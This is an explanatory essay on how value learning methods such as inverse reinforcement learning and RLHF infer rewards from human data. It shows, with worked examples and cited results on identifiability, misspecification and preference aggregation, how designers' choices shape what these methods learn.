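# Designer judgment in value learning methods presented as data-driven

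## How rewards are learned from data and what designers still decide

Value learning is a group of methods in artificial intelligence that use data about people to infer what they want, instead of specifying it by hand. The data can be recordings of people doing a task, or their answers when asked which of two program outputs is better. Engineers have used such methods to teach a helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use them to shape how the assistants reply.

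Researchers often call a learned reward data-driven, meaning that it comes from the data and not from the opinions of the people who built the system. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) breaks the training of a language model into its mathematical parts and labels the part that represents the goal "Data-Driven". But someone still has to decide which data to collect and from whom, what the data can express, how to settle disagreements, and which of several trained systems to release. Designer judgment means choices like these, which the data do not dictate and which can change what the system learns.

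### Why learn a reward at all

Most value learning feeds into reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. An arcade game's score can serve as the reward, but driving a car has no such score, so an engineer who wants to use reinforcement learning for it has to invent one.

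The published attempts are not encouraging. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars and worked out how nine of the reward functions score two trips. In one trip the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score. The remaining two get the order right, yet none of the nine demands safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of them came from a racing video game, so road-safety standards are unfair to it.)

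Part of this happens because designers leave things out. Knox and colleagues, using a phrase from an earlier paper on AI safety, write that a reward function that omits some property of the trip "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If the reward counts progress towards the destination but nothing about the passenger, hard acceleration carries no penalty, and the car will learn that in training. Adding the missing properties helps, but then someone has to weigh them against each other: collisions, fuel, wear on the car, obeying the law, passengers' comfort and the safety of people outside. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found that researchers still gave this design work too little attention.

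Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a car, disliked something in its driving, and adjusted the formula. So hand-written rewards already depend on a kind of data, the designer's reactions to what the program does. Value learning instead uses a fixed procedure to fit a reward to recorded behaviour or judgments, often other people's.

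Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that it is "seldom possible to specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world". His example is social media software whose makers told it to select posts that maximise clicks. Russell argues that such software will learn to make its users' clicks more predictable, which nobody wanted.

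### From demonstrations to reward weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

In the usual version the designers begin by describing the task as a set of situations, a set of possible actions, and the probabilities that lead from one situation to the next. Then they list features, the properties of a situation that the reward may depend on. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the reward is a weighted sum:

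R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … + wk·fk

Each f is a feature and each w its weight. The designers supply the features and the algorithm finds the weights. Pieter Abbeel and Ng make this division explicit in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they assume that the expert is maximising a linear combination of "known features". The helicopter work represented the pilot's preferences as weights on 24 such features.

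One of Arora and Doshi's examples is merging onto a motorway. Suppose the designers include only two features, seconds lost and metres of safety gap given up. A driver waits three seconds rather than cut in five metres closer to another car. If she is choosing what she prefers, five metres of gap matter to her at least as much as three seconds, so a metre is worth at least 0.6 seconds. Another day, keeping the same five metres would mean waiting ten seconds, and she cuts in, so a metre is worth at most two seconds. More recordings would narrow the range further, but they could never produce a weight for the noise she makes outside somebody's bedroom window, because the designers did not include noise as a feature.

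Nobody can do this by hand when there are many features. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) describes the loop that Ng and Russell proposed for recorded behaviour. The algorithm starts with random weights and compares the expert's recorded behaviour with behaviour the program has generated. It resets the weights so that the expert outscores the generated behaviour by as much as possible, trains a new behaviour on those weights, adds it to the comparison set, and repeats. When the loop ends, ordinary reinforcement learning can use the reward to train a car or a helicopter.

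Two parts of this procedure do not come from the demonstrations. The first is the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, which Ng and Russell themselves marked as a problem for later work. The second is the method for choosing among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. There are always many of these, including a useless one that assigns zero to everything. Ng and Russell chose among them using their own "natural heuristics", which were sensible preferences for rewards that made the expert's action much better than the next best, and for rewards that were small and confined to a few situations.

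### From comparisons to a trained assistant

People can recognise some behaviours that they would struggle to demonstrate. For example, almost anyone can tell which of two attempts by a one-legged robot is closer to a backflip, though few people could pilot the robot through one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relies on such judgments, and its design became the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

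Three processes run at the same time in their system. A program acts in a simulated world and tries to collect reward. The system cuts clips of one or two seconds from the program's behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, declares a tie, or says she cannot tell. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward that the first program tries to collect.

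To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives option A the score rA and option B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp is the exponential function. Take scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent, because only the gap counts. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

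Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. A run of B choices would pull the two scores together and eventually reverse their order.

The formula does not come from the data either. Sun and van der Schaar say that researchers traditionally chose it on heuristic grounds, and that simpler classifiers often do better when the annotations are noisy. Christiano and colleagues altered it by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent above to 71 and caps predictions at 95. They also discarded every pair that the person could not compare.

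For a chat assistant, people compare written answers instead of clips. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe the usual sequence in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Annotators, whom a developer pays or recruits to judge outputs, see a prompt with two or more answers and choose between them, generally under detailed instructions about what to favour. The developer takes a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text, and changes its last layer so that it outputs a score instead of words. Training this model on the comparisons produces the reward model. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the assistant to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where the assistant began. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

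In AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons instead of annotators, sometimes following written principles that the developer calls a constitution. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), for example, a model given video compares racing agents two at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks the agents.

In the 2017 experiments on simulated robots, 700 comparisons from a human rater brought the program close to its performance with the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons computed from the true reward, it did slightly better than with the true reward itself. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the program never got past the first level on human feedback.

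The paper's appendix reprints the instructions given to the contractors. For a four-legged robot called Ant, "the first priority is for the robot to be standing upright". Human feedback clearly beat artificial feedback on this task, and Christiano and colleagues attribute that to this instruction. For the driving game Enduro, the guide has two entries. Contractors were to favour passing as many cars as possible under one, and staying level with them under the other. The game and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the researchers' written instruction determines which behaviour is rewarded. For showpieces such as the backflip, the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

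### The case for learning, and the three claims inside it

Defenders of value learning give reasons for it that don't depend on removing designers. Ng and Russell, as quoted by Alexander, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is the practical benefit. A copied driving style may fail when the road surface changes, but a driver who knows the purpose of the trip can work out a new one. Christiano and colleagues argue that value learning widens the range of tasks that can be taught, since many have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". Their method let non-experts teach such goals while giving feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did. They hoped powerful systems would serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

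In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which start out uncertain what those preferences are, and which treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence. He considers the uncertainty important for safety because, in the mathematical models he cites, a machine unsure of its goal has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. When critics asked whose values he meant to put in, Russell replied that putting in values is "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid" (reprinted in Nathan Gardels's Noema Magazine article *Human-Compatible AI*). He says the machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with billions of different models if necessary.

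Calling a value learning method "data-driven" tends to imply three separate claims: that it needs less hand-coding, that it captures what people want more accurately than a designer's guess would, and that its results are more legitimate because its makers did not choose the values.

There is good evidence that learning rewards from data reduces hand-coding. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to train a backflip in under an hour, without writing a reward function for it.

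The accuracy of a learned reward is harder to judge when the true reward is unknown. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers hid each task's true reward from the program and later used it to grade the result. This tested whether comparisons can recover a known reward, and mostly they could. An assistant's answers have no known true reward to check against. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons, but one cannot tell from that figure how much of the shortfall is model error and how much is disagreement among people. Nathan Lambert complained in his newsletter, Interconnects, that developers call a preference model good when it improves the final product, whether or not it predicts preferences well.

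Neither avoiding hand-coding nor accurately predicting annotators' choices makes a reward model legitimate. A company might write a style guide, pay annotators to apply it, and train a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly. The model would replace a great deal of hand-coding and accurately record what the annotators chose, but the values would still be the company's. A rule that engineers write by hand, however, may be highly legitimate if the people it affects voted for it.

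When Gardels objected that cultures disagree, Russell answered that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's satisfaction would reflect their plurality, and that conflicts need trade-offs whoever makes the choice. That seems right, but adding up satisfaction is only one way to make those trade-offs, and somebody has to choose it. Russell's essay lists how to combine people's interests as an open problem, along with how to handle preferences that change over time and the wishes of malicious people. His proposal also differs considerably from RLHF, which usually pools many annotators' choices into one reward model, so objections to that pooling don't refute his proposal and his argument doesn't justify the pooling.

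In a 2018 research programme that Lambert and colleagues quote, Jan Leike and colleagues make a stronger version of the legitimacy claim, describing learning from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that enough feedback is available. This is a fair description of the algorithm, since the same code will fit whatever comparisons it receives, but no actual run of it is neutral in this sense. Lambert and colleagues reply that an organisation building a product must still say which ethics it used and whose preferences it counted.

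### What RLHF inherited from economics and control theory

Both pipelines assume that people have preferences and that numbers can represent them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace how this assumption came to seem natural. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook, advised readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey first treated these ideas quantitatively in 1931. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, a single numerical scale can represent them. This theorem is a designer's justification for writing a reward function to represent somebody's preferences.

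The methods for maximising such a number developed separately, in control theory. Richard Bellman's 1957 equation computes how much reward will follow from each situation, and engineers developed such tools for problems where they knew what counted as success, such as completing a manoeuvre with the least energy. The methods have stayed much the same since then, but their objectives have changed. Lambert summarises this change as a move from costs to rewards to preferences. Engineers wrote the costs themselves, the rewards came from an environment such as a game, and the preferences are functions fitted to what people said in the past.

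Lambert and colleagues separate the premises that scholars in these fields state openly from the assumptions that practitioners have picked up by habit. The stated premises include that preferences exist, that anyone's preferences can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. The habitual assumptions are more questionable. Practitioners work as if choices between two answers were an adequate basis for human values, one model could stand for many people, shifts in preferences with time and setting did no harm, and the comparison data were the only source of preferences in the finished model.

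There are reasons to doubt each of these assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns one consistent agent, not a pool of contractors. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no procedure for combining preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once. People come to like what they see often, so an annotator's thousandth judgment may differ from her first. Some economists hold that preferences are a convenient tool for describing behaviour and don't correspond to anything definite. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer, but the reward model must still give each poem a score.

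The history also clears up a dispute over the word "value", which means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in ordinary speech. Russell says he means the technical sense, in which a machine that knows his values brings him the right pizza, but many of his critics thought he meant the moral one. The history identifies assumptions that may fail, but experiments are needed to measure how much a particular assumption distorts a particular system.

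### Where the designers decide

The philosopher Steve Coyne, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), sorts the choices around annotators into selection, instructions and aggregation. He finds that developers make them in strikingly different ways and often give reasons that are "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". Taking both pipelines from beginning to end, the decisions fall in roughly this order:

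1. Features: which properties of a situation the reward may depend on.
2. Source of data: whose driving to record, or which annotators, users or AI models will do the comparing.
3. Instructions: what annotators should favour, and whether they answer with a choice, a ranking or free text.
4. Filtering: which records to discard, such as "can't tell" answers or the work of annotators who give too many unexpected ones.
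5. Aggregation: whether to average out disagreement between people or preserve it.
6. Base model: which pretrained model to turn into the reward model, with whatever leanings it already has.
7. Metric: which measurement counts as success.
8. Choice of final model: which of the trained candidates to release.

Designers can still face a version of the first decision when a neural network reads raw text or pixels and needs no list of features. Christiano and colleagues used no such list in their Atari experiments, but they had to decide what the program would be able to see. They covered the part of the screen that shows the score and stopped telling the program when it lost a life, because either would have revealed the goal. They had a good reason, which was to make the comparisons the program's only guide to its task, but they had to know the task beforehand to decide what to hide.

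## What mathematical results show the data cannot settle

### A missing feature

When designers leave a feature out, the weights on the features they kept can change. The following example is invented, but a standard fitting program would produce its numbers.

Researchers record drivers choosing between a 10-minute route and a 12-minute route. In half of the choices, only the shorter route passes a school, and 70 per cent of drivers take the longer one. In the other half, neither route passes a school, and 35 per cent take the longer one. The researchers fit the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices.

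If travel time is the only feature, the program cannot distinguish the two kinds of choice. Every choice is between a 12-minute route and a 10-minute one, and drivers took the longer route 52.5 per cent of the time. That percentage implies a reward gap of 0.10 (the natural logarithm of 52.5/47.5) over two minutes, or a weight on time of +0.05 per minute. Drivers therefore seem indifferent to travel time, or even to slightly prefer longer trips.

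The model can also include a feature for passing a school. The choices without a school give a gap of −0.62 for two extra minutes (the logarithm of 35/65), so time has a weight of −0.31 per minute. In the choices with a school, the longer route scores 0.85 higher even though its two extra minutes lower its score by 0.62. Avoiding the school must therefore add 1.47, so the school's weight is −1.47. These drivers dislike delay, but they would accept almost five extra minutes to avoid a school.

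Recording a million more trips would leave the time-only weight at +0.05. Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the errors that do not shrink as a sample grows. The weight also depends on where the researchers recorded the trips. It would have been +0.34 if nine in ten of the choices had involved a school, and −0.23 if one in ten had. Rodemann and colleagues argue that making no assumption about the population behind a sample amounts to making the strongest one, that the sample is fully sufficient.

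The time-only model's fit also doesn't reveal that a feature is missing, because the model reproduces the overall 52.5 per cent exactly. Somebody has to suspect that schools matter and check. Even then, the −1.47 could reflect concern about children, a low speed limit or queues of parents' cars, and these would imply different routes at midnight. Any system that learns from real trips, as Google Maps does, has far more candidates for the missing feature.

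### Letting people teach the features

A neural network can form its own features from raw measurements, such as the positions of a robot arm's joints, so designers do not have to write the feature list by hand. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that many more rewards then fit the same demonstrations, so the robot needs a large and varied set of demonstrations. For example, someone who carries a cup around a laptop may be protecting the laptop or may just like curved paths.

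Bobu and colleagues have people teach the features first. To teach distance from the laptop, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves it away. They call the recorded movement a feature trace. The algorithm assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace and, by default, that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. A trace of 11 positions therefore supplies 55 ordered pairs. A network learns the feature from such pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot then needs only a few demonstrations to find the weights. In another version, the robot starts with some features. If a person pushes its arm in a way that those features explain badly, the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

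On a real robot arm, this second version learned better rewards from less data than a network using raw measurements. The results were weaker when the teachers were novices using a simulator. Their traces still helped when one feature was missing, but building a whole reward from several noisy features did not help.

If users can teach a robot new features, its reward is not limited to what the designers thought of in advance, and some of the judgment can pass to users. The designers still choose the measurements, and nobody can teach a robot about schools if its measurements don't include them. They also set how many features the robot asks for and how low its confidence must fall before it asks for another. Bobu and colleagues tested only whether people could teach features the researchers had named to them, and most of the participants had technical backgrounds. It is less clear whether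 users would notice a missing feature and know how to demonstrate it, particularly one as abstract as comfort.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a reward

Even with a complete list of features, designers need an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without one, favoring the simplest explanation of people's behavior is not enough to infer what they want when they may act irrationally.

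They describe a person as a pair. The reward, R, is what she wants. The planner, p, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her skill, habits and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward gives her behaviour, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer has to infer a person's reward function R from her policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows π perfectly. More data cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything the person does.

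One theorem is that every reward is compatible with every behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question can be paired with any reward. For example, a driver who goes around the school may be a good planner who wants to keep children safe, or a bad planner who wants to frighten them. Both accounts predict the same driving.

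The second account is absurdly contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, which is the most general version of Occam's razor they know of. Then they construct three pairs that fit any behaviour:

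- The driver wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner is simply a record of what she does.
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks whichever action pays most at that moment.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does. Her reward is −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks whichever action pays least.

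A machine could not use any of these three pairs to help her, yet all are about as simple as an explanation can be. In any pair that fits her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of these three is only a line or two longer than that program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account of her is longer, and they label this remaining step a conjecture. A sensible account has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and the order of the questions can change one person's answers. Her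 behaviour alone does not contain this information.

Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If the reward in the correct pair is given a minus sign, and the planner is given another to cancel it, the new pair describes a driver who wants the reverse of what she really wants. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot separate a person's true reward from its exact opposite.

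Armstrong and Mindermann consider several possible ways around this. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above but allows mixtures of them. Program length also depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the right pair is a single symbol, but this would work only because the inventor had put the answer into the language.

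Something other than the data and simplicity must therefore rule out the bad pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. It is a belief, not derivable from observation alone, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge what someone else wants.

An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want Bob rather than money, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and call so that he wins more from her. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and her call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one could tell which reward is right from how she reached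 her decision, provided one knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for. One could also watch a real Alice on other occasions, but they point out that interpreting those occasions already involves a great many normative assumptions.

This result rules out only inference without assumptions, which no working system attempts. In the route example, the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that drivers choose the better route more often, which excludes both the driver who wants nothing and the driver who wants the opposite. The short list of features excludes the driver who values each turn for its own sake. Given those two assumptions, the data determine the weights of −0.31 and −1.47 uniquely. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will make the inference possible.

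Many of the assumptions needed are uncontroversial, such as that drivers do not want the reverse of everything they do. But people disagree about whether a man who scrolled through videos for two hours wanted to, or whether an annotator who keeps choosing the longer answer values length or mistakes it for care. The impossibility result does not show how much a designer's choice among sensible assumptions matters. That depends on how much the inferred reward changes when the assumption is slightly wrong.

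### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

A behavioural model is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. In the standard models, people either act optimally or choose noisily, favouring better actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward.

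The distance between two rewards can be measured on a scale from 0, when both rank all possible behaviours in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A proof for the noisy models shows that however small the difference between real and predicted behaviour is, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can still be close to 1.

This can happen when a driver has almost no preference between two roads. If she takes the left road 50.1 per cent of the time, the model infers that she prefers it, but a quirk the model omits could lower the figure to 49.9 and reverse the inference. The distance between the two rewards is then 1, although choosing the wrong road would leave her barely worse off, because the measure ignores how strong her preference is. Skalse and Abate defend their measure but acknowledge that it is strict and that other measures might allow weaker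 guarantees.

Skalse and Abate's result on discounting is more worrying. A discount rate is how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later, and published estimates for people vary widely. They prove that if the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

Suppose a reward gives a driver 990 points for entering a certain street and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. If the algorithm assumes that she values the next step's points at 99 per cent of this step's, the gain and the loss cancel, so nothing she does could be evidence for or against this part of the reward. If the right figure is 98 per cent, the loss counts as only 980, and each visit gains her 10 points. A driver with that reward would circle the block to collect them. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the gain would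 outweigh everything else in the reward.

The same holds for mistakes about where actions lead, such as a wrong map, but not for mistakes about how noisy people's choices are. A designer can get the amount of noise completely wrong and still recover the correct ranking of behaviours.

Designers could avoid some of these failures by excluding strange rewards. A reward based only on travel time and schools cannot add reward for entering a street. But as Skalse and Abate point out, the true reward has to be among those the designers allow. The time-only version of the route example excluded it.

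*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes attempts to improve the behavioural models. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The worst cases in the proofs therefore don't predict what usually happens. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step and ran into considerable practical difficulties. How much these problems matter also depends on what the reward is for. An engineer who only wants a car to copy good driving can use a reward that misrepresents the driver's motives, as long as the car drives well.

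### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only in relation to what else she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) illustrate this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet with a dull design. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

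A person's choice set is the set of options she is assumed to have been choosing among. Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four small grid worlds, with varying amounts of lava in the squares and a goal in one corner. Each simulated person picked the best path from her own choice set, and the robot interpreted her pick as if she had chosen from a different set. The table gives the average regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew her real options.

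| Options the robot assumed | Was the best path open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets in the first two rows must cancel, because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one error into the other. In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of the person's true preferences. In one case, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, and it left out the other path she actually had. Her choice was therefore the worst in the robot's set, and the robot concluded that she was seeking out lava and long walks.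 The largest regret in that row was almost 25, but the median was zero in all five rows, so most mistakes of this kind did no harm.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. They drew most of their choice sets at random, but people don't overlook options at random. In a separate test, they gave the simulated person a realistic blind spot by having it consider only paths that end at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

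Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem. An annotator sees both answers, so her choice set is known. But she doesn't choose which answers she compares, and when several annotators disagree, the selection of answers can determine the result.

### One reward for several annotators

Suppose five annotators rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A developer shows the annotators every pair equally often and trains one reward model on all their choices.

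| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Each number is the share of annotators who prefer the answer on the left. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. Yet the reward model, a Bradley-Terry fit, scores B highest at 0.31, with A at 0 and C at −1.24. It therefore predicts that people will prefer B to A 58 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent prefer A.

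The fit cannot match all three percentages at once, because no set of three scores would produce them. It instead matches each answer's total number of wins, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is a general property of the method. With unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores a candidate by its average success against all the others, which here is its total in the table divided by a constant.

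B wins only because C is included, though nobody ranks C first. If the developer leaves C out, A wins by three votes to two, even though every annotator's ranking of A and B stays the same. If the developer includes C and draws answers at random for comparison, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Someone who chooses which models write the candidate answers, or how many weak drafts to include, can therefore determine which answer the reward model scores highest, probably without realising it.

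Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the three who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for giving voters this kind of incentive to misreport.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" treats disagreement between annotators as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as an annotator's identity, mood or instructions. In the paper's main example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of the users come from richer families and would prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the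 grant out. If including the information lowers satisfaction by one unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20 per cent, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 units, but the comparisons record only that four in five users preferred to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their average value to people when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. In the Pell Grant case the distributions differ, because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the average in every case from comparisons alone, however many it has. Failing to rank options by their average value isn't always bad, because counting votes instead of adding up satisfaction gives less influence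 to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to such people could be dangerous.

They propose having the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of their model, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77 per cent on the harmlessness half. On the combined data this fell to 53 per cent, so the model had detected the mixture without being given information about it.

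The ranges are useful for safety. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A version with ranges did so 13 per cent of the time when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, and it was almost as good at judging helpfulness. Without that adjustment, its rate was 32 per cent. The ranges show disagreement, but the designers still have to decide how to handle it. Here they decided that an answer some annotators would strongly object to should get a low score.

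### How far short the result can fall

More recent proofs bound how much satisfaction people can lose in this way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

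Gölz and colleagues assume that each person answers according to her own Bradley-Terry model, with satisfaction running from 0 to 1 and a number β for how reliably she picks what she prefers. If one answer is ideal for her and the other worthless, she picks the ideal one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

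(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This comes to about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. The limit gets worse as people become more reliable. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their error rate shows how strongly they feel, but someone who never errs gives the same answer whether she cares a little or a lot.

The proof constructs a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5 per cent of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones. The special answer is worth about two and a half times as much on average as any other, but no amount of comparison data would reveal which one it is.

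Some methods reach this limit and others do worse. Nash learning from human feedback selects an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat on average. In the example with five annotators, it would choose A whether or not C is an option. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the lower limit. When β is large, ordinary RLHF has at least about twice that distortion, even if the developer does not restrict how far the assistant moves from its starting point. Developers normally do restrict that movement, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no upper limit.

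These failures arise when annotators compare different answers from those the assistant tends to give. The reward model fits common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones, and the assistant may have to choose between answers that annotators rarely compared. So it matters where a developer gets its comparison pairs. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chat models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

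Developers may be able to do better by recording more about people. The lower limit applies to every method only when each person makes a single comparison. With several comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues leave open that an elaborate method could use the patterns in each person's answers, though the limit still holds for RLHF and Nash learning. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead allow the assistant to give different answers to different groups of users. Their algorithm achieves the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when the groups overlap, and it comes close to a distortion of 1 for any group whose members share a favourite answer. But somebody has to name the groups before training, so a minority that the designers don't think to name gets no guarantee of its own. Small groups also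 need more data.

### From worst cases to real systems

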